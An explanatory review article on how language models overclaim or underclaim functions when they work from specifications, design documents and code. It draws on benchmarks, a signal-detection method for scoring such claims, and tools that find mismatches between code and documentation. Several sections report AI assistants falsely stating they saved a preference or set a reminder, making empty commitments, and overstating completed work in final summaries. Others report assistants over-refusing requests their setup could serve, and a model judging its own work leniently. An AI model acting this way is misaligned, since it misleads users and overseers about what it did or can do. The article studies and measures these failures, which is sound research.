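# How language models overclaim functions when they work from engineering documents

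## What does it mean for a model to claim a function it lacks?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue text. Developers give these models engineering texts, such as specifications, design documents, manuals and code, and ask for summaries, answers or new documentation. The output sometimes contains an overclaim, which is a statement that a system has a function it lacks or has done something it has not. An underclaim is a statement that a system lacks a function it has. A function here means something a system can do in actual use, such as storing a memory or sending an email.

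Overclaiming is hardest to study when the document describes the system the model runs in. No published controlled study appears to give a model an engineering document about itself and then score which functions it claims. The closest is a case study in Waites's *Artificial Organisations* (2026), in which a group of cooperating agents, all running on Claude models, drafted a paper about their own system from its source code and some informal notes. A checking agent rejected six drafts in a row about the system's mechanisms. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that either have models describe software other than the system they run in or ask models about themselves without giving them a document.

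### The model and the system around it

The correct answer to "Can you remember me?" depends on how the assistant is set up. The model itself normally keeps nothing between conversations. It works from what it learned in training and the text in each request. When an assistant does remember a user, other software has saved a note after one session and inserted it into the model's input at the start of the next.

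Engineers call that surrounding software the harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness. They divide H into six parts:

- an observation interface, which turns screens, logs and files into input the model can use
- a context manager, which selects what enters that input
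- a control loop, which decides when the model runs again and when it stops
- an action interface, which turns the model's output into real operations
- a store for state and files
- a layer that checks and limits what the agent does

A claim such as "I can remember you" is true or false of the whole deployed system, which includes the model and its harness, tools, stored data and permissions. Memory records are kept in a store, and a context manager selects which ones the model receives. Both are part of the harness, so the same model can have a memory in one product and none in another.

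Whether a model has a function can also depend on the date and on what the user pays. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* that OpenAI released a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and only later made it a default. So "I can run your code" was true only for GPT-4 users who had the interpreter.

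Their own data come from a free public chat service that ran in 2023 and 2024. The service sent the model only the message history and a few settings, and users could not open accounts, so memory across sessions was impossible. A few users assumed the model had it anyway. When one asked "do you remember our last convo?", the assistant replied that it could not. Another user explained that a laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the assistant answered, "Would you like to continue our conversation?" The researchers found only eight such conversations, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is.

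*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same point experimentally by keeping the requests fixed and changing the harness. One of its five setups has no tools, and another has a few basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each add one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts across sessions, or a way to pass requests to human staff. Suppose a user asks the assistant to remember a shellfish allergy for next time, and it replies, "I'll remember that." It can keep that promise only in the setup with memory, and only if the model also calls the tool that writes the note.

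With no tools and no description of their runtime, four small open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters) made empty promises or false reports in 45.9% of replies overall and 82% of replies to memory requests. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, did so in 4.4% of replies overall. That figure may be biased because the model judged its own replies, but the gap is far too wide for self-judging to explain much of it.

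Researchers who label such claims judge them by what the assistant can do in its deployment. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied assistants that said they were calling the police or alerting staff, and argues for this standard regardless of what other deployments can do. An assistant connected to the security desk can truthfully report that it has called security, but Lee's assistants had no such connection. Lee suspects that models infer abilities from the role in their instructions. A real water-park assistant could summon staff, so a model given that title writes as if it could too. The experiments fit this explanation but did not test it directly. The codebook in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) follows a similar rule. It counts claims to capabilities or limits the assistant does not have, and excludes claims about things it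 can do, such as searching the internet.

### What engineering documents record

An engineering document is any text that describes what a system does or should do: a specification, a design document, a README (the introductory file in a code repository), a manual, a tool description, or the code itself. Many are written before the software exists. In the workflow described in *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a team writes a functional specification of what the software should do, then a technical plan for building it, then the code. Some teams maintain the specification afterward and use automated tests to keep it in line with the code, while others let it go out of date once the code works, and the file may look much the same either way.

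According to *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), documentation drifts from the code because compilers and automated tests continuously check the code, but nothing does the same for the documentation.

But some statements in these documents were never true. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, examined context files, the notes that developers write for coding agents to load at the start of every session. They checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders against the code and estimate that only 2.2% were real errors, including some folders from a planned layout that nobody had built. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others matched the code much less often. The code already violated 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written. One file told agents not to import a user-interface library called MUI because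 "we are actively removing it", while the code still contained 132 imports of it. That instruction is sensible, but a model that turns it into a description ("this project does not use MUI") makes a false statement based on a real document.

The six rejected drafts in Waites's case study, which models wrote, similarly mixed features that existed in the code, features that were possible but that nobody had built, and things that had happened once. In one draft, agents "routinely" used metadata to decide which earlier work was relevant, but the only evidence was one occasion when a user had directed the system to do so. The six rejections should not all be counted as overclaims, though, because the checking agent compared drafts with the available documentation, and some of the functions it rejected did exist. Better documentation resolved the objections without any change to the software.

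A system can lack a function even when its code includes it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, a companion chatbot they had built with three layers of memory and run for a month with nine colleagues. Lita's design and code both included a step for merging new observations into old ones, but two of the layers never carried it out in deployment. The code compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese entries had no spaces.

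### Four false claims about one missing memory

In an invented example, a company's assistant can read the design document of the product it runs in. One line reads "Conversation history: current session only. Long-term memory: phase 2." Nobody has built phase 2. A returning user asks whether the assistant knows her from last week, and it tells her it remembers past sessions. Depending on how the reply continues, it can contain any of four false claims.

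| Subject of the claim | What the assistant tells the user | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the documented system | "This product stores a memory of past sessions." | The document, then the code and the running product |
| A function of the speaker | "I remember our past sessions." | The harness the assistant runs in |
| An action by the speaker | "I've saved your settings for next time." | The log of tool calls |
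| The speaker's future success | "Next week I'll get your settings right." | The results of repeated attempts |

An assistant summarising a competitor's design document could make the same false feature claim, because the error requires only a misreading of "phase 2". *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) contains a real case of this type, in which the documented system was code that the model had just written. The task was to predict which child-welfare cases would come back if the agency did not take them up. The code was trained both on cases the agency had taken up and on cases it had not, so it did not predict this risk, but the model wrote that it ranked cases by the intended risk. When the prompt gave context about the task, such misleading claims appeared in 8.1% of replies from the study's initial set of models and in 0.15% of replies from a later set of frontier models.

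To say "I remember our past sessions," the assistant has to take the extra step of identifying itself with the product in the document. Whether the claim is true then depends on the deployed system rather than the document. If the engineers finished phase 2 last Tuesday and forgot to update the file, the claim is true even though the document contradicts it. If the file listed long-term memory as complete but the memory layer failed in the way Lita's did, the assistant would be overclaiming even though it reported the document faithfully. Scoring claims only by their agreement with the document can therefore miss overclaims that testing the deployment would reveal.

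A model's own statement is weak evidence of whether it has a function. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' behaviour correlated less with their own answers about themselves (0.24) than with other models' answers about themselves (0.35). That result concerns behaviour in general, and functions such as memory may be easier or harder for a model to report.

A model can falsely claim to have taken an action whether or not it has the function to do so. O'Brien and colleagues quote an assistant that told a user "I have set a reminder for you" on a service with no reminders. When Tang and colleagues provided a memory tool, 10.4% of the small models' replies still reported that a preference "has been saved" when the model had made no call to save it. Checking the list of available tools would be enough to catch the false reminder claim, but catching the unsaved preference requires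 checking the log.

The false forecast in the table is certain to fail because nothing will save the user's settings until next week. Tang and colleagues call a promise like this an empty commitment, and anyone who knows the configuration can recognize it as soon as the assistant makes it. Once phase 2 exists, the same forecast may still fail for other reasons, such as the memory returning the wrong note. In that case the system has the function but performs it badly, and measuring how badly takes many attempts.

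The invented assistant could also underclaim. If phase 2 went live, it might keep answering from the old file that it could not remember past sessions. Tang and colleagues measure a related error, over-refusal, which means declining a request that the setup can serve. With a scheduler available, their small models declined 7% of the requests they could have served, and one of them, Qwen3.5 9B, declined 15%. *DocPrism* (2025), which presents a tool for finding mismatches between code and its documentation, makes a similar distinction between over-promises and under-promises. It gives under-promises lower priority because it treats them as gaps in the text, not errors. An assistant's underclaim is worse than a gap because it gives the user a false answer. A model that denied every function would never overclaim, so a count of false claims has to allow for response bias, a general tendency to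 answer yes or no whatever the question.

### Hallucination, overconfidence and lying

Hallucination covers fluent output that is false or unsupported on any subject, while an overclaim concerns only what a system can do or has done. Lee separates false claims about one's own abilities from factual errors and departures from a source text, because such claims misrepresent the speaker. Hallucinations and overclaims may still share causes. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) lists several possible sources of hallucination, including poor judgement of uncertainty, weak tracking of where information came from, and too low a bar for asserting things. An assistant that loses track of the words "phase 2" could overclaim for any of these reasons.

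Overconfidence is a matter of degree. A model is overconfident when it overestimates how often it will succeed, for example when it succeeds on only half of the tasks it rates at an 80% chance of success. One false statement about memory cannot show this, and an overconfident model may well have every function it claims.

Whether a false claim is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites one common definition on which a model is honest if it refrains from statements it does not believe. On that definition, an assistant that claims to have a memory function because it misread "phase 2" as finished work has overclaimed without lying. Calling the claim a lie would require evidence that the model represented the function as missing and claimed it anyway.

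## How can false claims about functions be counted?

To account for response bias, a fair test has to count both the real functions an assistant acknowledges and the false claims it makes. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure how much people exaggerate their knowledge, and testers can adapt the psychologists' solution to models.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

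In a 1972 consumer survey, Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with items that did not exist. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) developed the idea into a standard test. Its questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, from fine arts to physical sciences. Each category contains 12 real items and 3 foils, which are plausible names for things that do not exist. One foil is "cholarine", which resembles chlorine. People rate each item from 0 (never heard of it) to 6 (know it very well), and any rating above 0 for a foil is a false claim.

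In the first study, 137 students gave ratings above 0 to 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils. Paulhus and colleagues used signal detection theory to measure separately how well a respondent tells real items from foils (sensitivity) and how readily the respondent says yes to any item (response bias). They chose this over counting the claimed foils because people who claim more foils often claim more real items too, so the raw count mixes exaggeration with knowledge. Foils also make up only a fifth of the answers, which makes a score based on them alone less reliable.

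### Sensitivity and bias

The theory assumes that each item gives the respondent some amount of evidence and that the respondent says yes when the evidence passes a threshold. Real items give more evidence than foils on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both can be calculated from H, the share of real items claimed, and F, the share of foils claimed:

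d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. A respondent who claims foils as often as real items has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the respondent says yes easily, and a positive c means the respondent needs a lot of evidence. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign of c, so that higher scores mean more claiming.)

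A tester could list 20 functions that an assistant has and 20 that it lacks, then ask two models in the same harness whether they have each one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real functions claimed | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Foils claimed | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct answers | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Bias (c) | −0.51 | +0.51 |

Model A overclaims four times as often as model B because it answers yes more readily, but the two are equally good at distinguishing the functions they have from the ones they lack. Model B's caution leads to eight underclaims, compared with two for model A. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm each type of error does. A false yes about medication reminders, for example, could do more harm than a false no.

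The difference also matters when developers try to reduce overclaiming. If a new instruction turned model A into model B, false claims would fall by three quarters, but the model would be no better at distinguishing functions it has from those it lacks. Something similar seems to happen with refusals. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to models' refusals of unsafe requests, and its title states the result. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses them to study when models act. Neither paper tests claims about functions.

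The formulas break down when a share is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The study of system prompts used a log-linear correction, which adds half a claim to each count and one item to each total. With that correction, a model that denied all 40 functions would score a d′ of 0 and a c of about 1.98. It would never overclaim, but a d′ of 0 means that it could not tell its real functions from the foils.

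Because the test has only 40 items, the 95% interval for either model's d′ is wide, running from about 0.6 to 2.5 by the usual approximation. The two models could therefore differ a good deal in sensitivity without the test detecting it. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread for real items and foils. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that this assumption failed for every model it tested on separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The slope, which is 1 when the spreads are equal, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

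If the slope were 0.6 in the invented test, a version of model A cautious enough to claim only 2 foils would still claim about 15 real functions, three more than model B. Model A would then have a real advantage that the equal d′ scores don't show. Graded answers help because the tester can use them to calculate H and F at several thresholds. Paulhus and colleagues did this with their seven-point scale and averaged the results over six cutoffs.

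### Choosing the foils

Suppose the models in the invented test had read the assistant's design document. Ten of the foils are unbuilt functions that the document lists as planned, and the other ten are never mentioned in it. Model A claims 7 of the 10 planned functions and 1 of the 10 unmentioned ones.

Model A rarely claims a function that the document doesn't mention, but it often reports planned functions as finished. Its d′ is 2.56 when the foils are unmentioned functions and 0.76 when they are planned ones. If the model were only biased toward answering yes, its eight false claims should fall about evenly across the two groups. A split at least as uneven as the observed one would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Clearer status labels in the document might therefore help more than a general instruction to be cautious.

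Model A's c also changes, from −0.90 with the planned foils to 0 with the unmentioned ones, although the model answered all the questions in one session and may have used a single threshold. The change occurs because c is measured from the midpoint between real items and foils, which moves when the foils become harder. Bias scores from tests with different foils are therefore not directly comparable.

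The split does not quite prove that the document caused the false claims. Teams tend to plan functions that similar products already have, so model A might have claimed the same seven without reading the document. A tester could check this by writing two versions of the document, each listing a different half of the foils as planned. If the false claims changed to match the version model A read, the document would be responsible.

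Foils can also vary in difficulty without any document. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) took 1,929 trivia questions and had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each: a plausible one from the right category, a related one that was clearly wrong, and one from a different subject. The model under test judged all three, along with its own answer, so the same questions were used to compare difficulty levels. In a test of functions, long-term memory might be a hard foil for a chat assistant and control of a coffee machine an easy one. A low rate of false claims on easy foils would be weak evidence that the assistant rejects hard ones.

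The real items on the list may also affect the number of false claims. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that people were more likely to claim to know nonexistent finance terms, such as "reversed index", when these appeared beside well-known terms like "bond" and "debt" than beside obscure ones. The explanation, as summarised by the journal OBHDP (2025), is that people who recognise the real terms infer that they know the subject, and so must know the invented terms too. The seven studies tested people, but it would be wise to use the same real items when comparing two models.

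### What does the bias score measure?

Paulhus and colleagues interpret their bias score as measuring self-enhancement, the tendency to see or present oneself too favourably. In their first study, bias predicted scores on a narcissism questionnaire (a standardised coefficient of 0.35), while sensitivity predicted IQ scores (0.52). In a later study, they warned some students that the list contained nonexistent items. These students claimed less, but the more narcissistic among them still claimed more than the others.

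Later studies have mostly failed to support this interpretation. *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (Ludeke and Makransky, 2016) compared 704 adults' self-reports with ratings by people who knew them and with a test of cognitive ability. The bias scores were unrelated to how much people misrepresented themselves on either measure, but were consistently related to careless responding. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (Keller, Bieleke and colleagues, 2021) studied 168 people, mostly students, and found that those who claimed to know nonexistent mathematical concepts were more confident about solving maths problems but no more narcissistic. It also cites an online study of more than 1,500 people in which the correlation with narcissism was only 0.12.

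*The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*, a web page from Paulhus's department at the University of British Columbia, limits the link between overclaiming and narcissism to topics that the respondent values. That could explain some of the failures to find this link, but the larger samples still give little reason to read a bias score as a measure of vanity.

For models, the dispute affects what a tester can conclude from c, but a claim to have a nonexistent function is false whatever caused it. A strongly negative c could come from training that rewards agreeable answers, or from answering without consulting the document, which would be the closest equivalent of careless responding. To check whether a model says yes regardless of the question, a tester can also ask the reverse, "Does this product lack long-term memory?" A model that answers yes to both questions is not using the document.

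People's opinion of their own expertise predicts false claims better than their narcissism does. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more nonexistent financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning them that some concepts were fictitious did not weaken this link. In an experiment on geography, raising people's opinion of their own expertise led them to claim familiarity with places that do not exist. Real expertise modestly reduces false claims, according to an analysis of 17 studies by Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning that OBHDP (2024) summarises.

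If models behaved similarly, telling them "you are an expert assistant" could make them overclaim more without giving them any new function. That would fit Lee's suspicion that models infer their abilities from the role they are given, but studies of people cannot confirm that suspicion.

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, tried the questionnaire on GPT-3.5 as a possible measure of hallucination. The model got a perfect score in both of the first two sessions, which left nothing to analyse, and Speed dropped the questionnaire.

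Those scores do not show that GPT-3.5 never overclaimed. The items test whether someone has heard of a name, which gives an advantage to a model trained on a vast amount of text. Knowing that cholarine is not a chemical does not help a model know whether its harness can send email. The questionnaire had also been in use for years, so the model may have seen the foils in training, although Speed did not consider this a major concern.

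*PhantomBench* (2026) avoids familiar foils by generating new ones. It combines words or word fragments from real concepts into plausible names, then discards any that appear in a web-scale collection of text. A test of functions needs to check instead that the particular deployed system lacks each foil function, because a common function such as long-term memory will appear all over the web.

### One set of judgments, four rates

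Real tasks do not come with a prepared list of foils, so researchers usually have judges read a model's output and flag the false claims. The result depends heavily on what they count.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took the opening requests from 178 user sessions on a commercial platform for scientific work and ran each request once with each of nine models, giving 1,602 runs. Three language models judged every run, producing 4,806 assessments. The judges had a list of the actions taken in each run and could open the files it left behind. They applied the tag "overclaiming" if the final answer overstated the "quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done". The tag therefore mostly covers claims about actions, such as having completed an analysis, as well as overstated certainty. It does not measure whether models claim functions like memory.

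| What is counted | Share tagged as overclaiming |
|---|---|
| Assessments | 31.4% |
| Runs tagged by at least one judge | 54.4% |
| Runs tagged by at least two judges | 26.9% |
| Runs tagged by all three judges | 12.9% |

These data support both "more than half of runs overclaim" and "about one run in eight overclaims", depending on how many of the three judges must flag a run for it to count. Half of the flagged runs were flagged by only one judge. The rates in the table imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges are therefore detecting a real difference between runs, but they often disagree about whether a particular answer overclaims.

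Requiring all three judges to agree would reduce false alarms but miss overclaims that only one or two of them noticed. No human scored any of the runs, so the most accurate threshold is unknown.

The differences between models are harder to attribute to the judges. The tag appeared on 6.4% of assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the three judges, and although it was the strictest overall, it was markedly less strict with its own work. Even if it never flagged itself, the other two judges would have flagged it in only 9.6% of their assessments on average.

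Brueckner and colleagues also found more overclaiming on tasks with attached files (33.9% of assessments) than on tasks without (25.4%). The files themselves may not be the cause, because users chose which requests to attach them to, and those requests differed in other ways. They were harder, with a majority of judges calling 35.6% of the runs with files fully successful, compared with 50.7% of those without. They also required more work with data and more output files, so the models had more steps to report on and the judges had more material to check the reports against. The comparison covers 125 tasks with files and 53 without, and a few unusual tasks in the smaller group could shift its rate by several percentage points.

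Probably few of these files were engineering documents about a system, since the requests came from scientists and the most common format was Word. Running the same request with and without its file would give much better evidence.

### Counting replies, claims or opportunities

Model A's eight false claims in the invented test can be correctly reported as 40% of the foils, 31% of the 26 functions it claimed, or 20% of its 40 answers, but only the first figure is the F used to calculate d′ and c.

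The choice is harder with free text, because the length of a reply depends on the model. A reply that describes 20 functions and gets one wrong has an error rate of 5% per claim, while a reply that describes two and gets one wrong has a rate of 50%. Counting by reply scores them the same, since each contains an error. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models wrote about a person from only three known facts, and longer outputs tended to have higher rates of unsupported claims (a correlation of 0.59). A judge still found a rate of 45.1% for the most concise model. A study that compares models should therefore report both the number of claims and the share that are false, so that readers can tell whether a model makes more false claims because it writes more or because a larger share of its claims are false.

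A model can also have a low rate of overclaiming because it often stops before writing its final summary, which leaves it little chance to exaggerate there. In K-Bench, Nemotron 3 Ultra had the lowest overall quality score of the nine models, yet judges tagged it for overclaiming slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 (27.3% against 32.6%). This may be partly because 65% of Nemotron's runs stopped before it had finished, against 4% for Claude Opus 5. Across all the models, judges tagged only 19% of these unfinished runs for overclaiming.

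### Deciding which claims are false

Judges also need something to check a claim against. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two standards in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. An answer fails the reference faithfulness standard if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. It fails the factual correctness standard only if a claim contradicts the reference or states a specific falsehood. An answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails only the first standard.

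Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. A second person independently labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed closely (kappa of 0.81). Automated judges agreed with the human labels much less closely. For most pairings of judge and answering model, agreement improved when the judge was instructed to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness.

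The same thing could easily go wrong with functions. A judge working only from an outdated design document, with instructions to flag unsupported claims, would count a true claim about a newly added function as an overclaim. Faithfulness is the right standard for testing whether a model summarised a document accurately. To check claims about a deployed system, the tester needs its configuration, its behaviour or an implementation audit of its code and logs. The tester needs the same evidence for the "never mentioned" foils in the invented test, because a system may have a function that the document doesn't mention.

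### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even with the right standard, a judge will miss some overclaims and flag some honest answers. If a sample of human labels shows how often each mistake happens, a standard formula can correct the overall rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

true rate = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

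Here p is the share of answers the judge flags, r is the share of real overclaims it catches, and s is the share of honest answers it passes. Suppose a judge catches 90% of overclaims and passes 90% of honest answers. If 5% of answers contain an overclaim, the judge will flag 4.5% of all answers correctly and 9.5% wrongly, or 14% in total. The formula converts this 14% back to the true rate of 5%.

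The human-labelled sample needs to be fairly large. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to bring the width of the 95% interval below 10 percentage points.

Correcting for the judge's errors matters most when overclaiming is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge caught 87.1% of true matches and correctly rejected 96.8% of non-matches. With those error rates, a raw figure of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but a raw figure of 5% falls to about 2%. Frontier models often score in that lower range. Tang and colleagues report 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, and even a good judge's false alarms could make up much of a figure that low.

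A judge that misses most errors can make the count far too low. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for real users, the judge caught only about 20% of the known types of defect. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%. Even that range is rough, because the 20% refers to types of defect and the 10% to individual turns in a conversation. If the judge flags nothing, the formula can't estimate the true rate, which could be almost anything.

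### Why denials are harder to check

A checker can tell from a claimed function what to look for. If an assistant says it can send email, the checker can look for an email tool in its configuration, or ask it to send a message and check whether it arrives. If the assistant has no such tool, the claim is false.

An assistant that says it cannot send email will usually not try, so the checker has no attempt to observe and must trigger the function another way, perhaps by rewording the request or calling the tool directly. If that also fails, the function may be missing, or the checker may not have found the right wording. "I can't" may also mean "I'm not allowed to", which can be true when a deployed system's permissions block an installed tool.

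A denial should in principle be easier to refute than a claim, because one delivered email proves that the function exists, while one failed email may only mean that a server was down. In practice, it is hard to get an assistant to try a function it says it lacks. Someone reading conversation logs is therefore likely to find more of the overclaims than of the underclaims, and may conclude that a model exaggerates more than it does. Testers can avoid this bias by using a fixed list of functions they have already seen working, because any denial of a function on the list is a known error.

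## Do models invent features when they describe a documented system?

A model that describes software other than the system it runs in can overclaim by inventing a feature or by stating that a real feature works in cases it does not cover. Searching the code for the feature's name will expose many invented features, but it will not expose overstated ones, because those features are in the code.

### Documentation for real software

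*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents write user documentation for open-source projects. Each of the 292 tasks gave the agent a project's code and documentation as they stood before a real change, along with either the code change or a report of something missing from the documentation. The agent had to decide whether the documentation needed an update and, if so, write it in a single attempt. In 87 of the tasks, the right decision was to change nothing.

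The seven agents ran on two GPT models, two Claude models and three Chinese models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max. They could search the project's files and run commands but had no internet access, because in 26 of 85 runs in an earlier trial, agents had looked up the human-written documentation for the same change. The best agent scored 47.3 out of 100, where 100 means meeting every requirement.

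A separate audit of 1,267 submissions recorded what was wrong with them. A submission could have several problems.

| Problem | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a step or decision that readers need to finish their task | 45.5% |
| Misstates a real feature, such as its scope, default or compatibility | 36.6% |
| Leaves out a core concept or capability | 32.5% |
| Leaves out a prerequisite, such as a permission or version | 21.0% |
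| Invents a command, behaviour, guarantee or similar | 6.1% |

About 77 submissions contained an invented feature, and about 464 misstated something real. Not all misstatements were overclaims, since a writer can also understate what a feature does.

Liu and colleagues compared their automated scoring with human judgments, and the two agreed on 93.9% of 330 criteria. They report no such check of the audit labels. Two of the researchers work for Promptless, a company that builds documentation agents. The audit also has no matching figures for human writers, who make the same mistakes. For example, a person writing the published documentation for dlt, a data-loading tool, included a command for compacting Iceberg tables that the Iceberg library does not have. The command resembles one for Delta, a different table format.

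### The Helm 4 default

One of the misstatements concerned Helm, a program that installs and upgrades applications on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Helm can work out the necessary changes itself or leave this to the Kubernetes server, a method called Server-Side Apply. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that Helm 4 uses Server-Side Apply by default when installing or upgrading applications.

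The agent's opening statement about Helm 4's default is true of new installations. But when a user upgrades an application that was installed with Helm 3, Helm 4 keeps using the old method unless the user switches. The agent explained this exception later in the same text, but anyone who read only the opening statement would expect the wrong default for these upgrades. In 6.4% of the audited submissions, the agent similarly found the correct fact and then dropped, weakened or contradicted it while writing.

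Liu and colleagues count the Helm error as a misstatement because Server-Side Apply exists, though they accept that others could reasonably call it a hallucination. The classification depends on how specifically a tester defines each function. Helm 4 has Server-Side Apply, but it doesn't automatically switch applications installed with Helm 3 to it. A tester who listed that automatic switch as a separate function would count the error as an invention.

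In many of the audited errors, the agent presented behaviour that holds under narrow conditions as true in general. Similarly, one of the drafts that Waites's agents wrote about their own system described a single event as a routine.

Two faults found in the records of the agents' work may explain such errors. In 33.1% of submissions, the agent stopped before it reached the code, test or specification that would have settled a question, and made a plausible assumption instead. In 26.3%, it misread partial evidence or generalised from it, for example by treating one branch of the code as the rule. Longer runs did not clearly have fewer of these faults. Agents put almost no extra effort into harder tasks (the rank correlation between effort and difficulty was about 0.03).

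Some agents documented changes that gave users nothing new, describing internal components as features because their names sounded like features. The agent running GPT-5.5 edited the documentation in 64 of the 87 tasks that called for no edit, compared with 13 for the agent running Claude Opus 4.8. These additions are not necessarily false. A few of the 87 tasks may also have needed an edit, since some were labeled as needing none only because nobody updated the documentation within 90 days.

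Omissions can also mislead readers. "The app can export reports" is an overextension if the writer has left out that only administrators can do so. Qiao and Dick (2026), in *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, report that models asked to process a hardware datasheet in one pass leave out relevant specifications, even when the whole datasheet fits in their input. If one of those specifications is a temperature limit, the summary will make the component look more capable than it is.

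### Faithful to the document, wrong about the software

The agents in DoGBench could read the code. A model that has only the documentation is likely to repeat any errors in it.

*DocPrism* uses the term "over-promise" for documentation of behaviour that the code does not implement. Its example is `set_test_mode`, a function in the Python data analysis library pandas. According to its description, the function keeps track of whether pandas has used numexpr, a library that speeds up calculations, by storing "True" after each successful use. The function's code only switches a test mode on or off and empties a list of results. A model that repeated the description would wrongly state that the function records numexpr use.

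Pandas may still have the feature, because the list is shared and another part of the library could be adding the entries. *DocPrism* compares one function with its own description, so it can show that a sentence is in the wrong place but not that the whole system lacks a feature.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in the documentation of Apache Commons Lang, a Java library. The library's `startsWithAny` method checks whether a piece of text begins with any of several others. According to the documentation, the method treated capital and small letters as the same, so "HELLO World!" would count as starting with "hell". The code actually treated them as different. A model that answered a programmer's question from the documentation would have overclaimed without inventing or exaggerating anything. The developers later corrected the documentation by changing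 one word.

Such errors are fairly common even in popular software. *DocPrism* confirmed errors in 211 of 1,991 functions (11%) from 20 well-known projects. Of the 352 errors confirmed, 30% were documented features missing from the function's code. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers checked only the functions their tool had flagged. But the 352 include the pandas case, and others like it may not be errors in the system as a whole.

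### Finding the mismatches

Simply asking a model to compare code with its documentation does not work well. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged more than 90% of the functions in the *DocPrism* study, often because the documentation left out a minor detail of the code. *DocPrism* therefore has the model sort its findings into over-promises, contradictions and undocumented details, and then discards the undocumented details. This reduced the share of flagged functions to 17%, and 63% of those had a real error. About a third of the false findings arose because the function under review called another function whose behavior the model could not see.

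CASCADE runs the existing function against tests that a language model writes from the documentation. A failed test could mean that the documentation is wrong or that the model wrote a bad test. To find out which, the model writes a new version of the function from the documentation alone, and CASCADE runs the same tests on that version. It reports an error only if the new version passes a test that the existing code failed, and fails none that the existing code passed. For `startsWithAny`, a suitable test would check whether "HELLO World!" starts with "hell".

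Kiecker and colleagues tried this on 71 functions, each with its original faulty documentation and the developers' correction. They also put the question directly to GPT-4.1 mini, the model CASCADE uses. Treating each report of an error as a "yes" gives the following values for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c).

| Method | Faulty documentation flagged | Correct documentation flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
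| Asking whether the two are consistent | 67% | 58% | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Asking whether there is an inconsistency | 54% | 42% | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| Asking whether they are consistent, with the surrounding code | 46% | 36% | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Asking whether there is an inconsistency, with the surrounding code | 29% | 19% | 0.3 | +0.7 |
| CASCADE | 21% | 3% | 1.1 | +1.4 |

Rewording the question or adding context changed how readily the model reported an error but hardly improved its ability to find one. Running tests did improve that ability, although CASCADE's d′ is uncertain because it is based on only 15 correct reports and two false alarms. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and a frontier model might do much better when asked directly.

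CASCADE missed 56 of the 71 errors. Its reports were right 88% of the time when half of the documentation was faulty, but only 39% of the time when a tenth was faulty, a share closer to what a developer would face. It still found 13 previously unknown errors in other projects, and the developers have fixed 10 of them.

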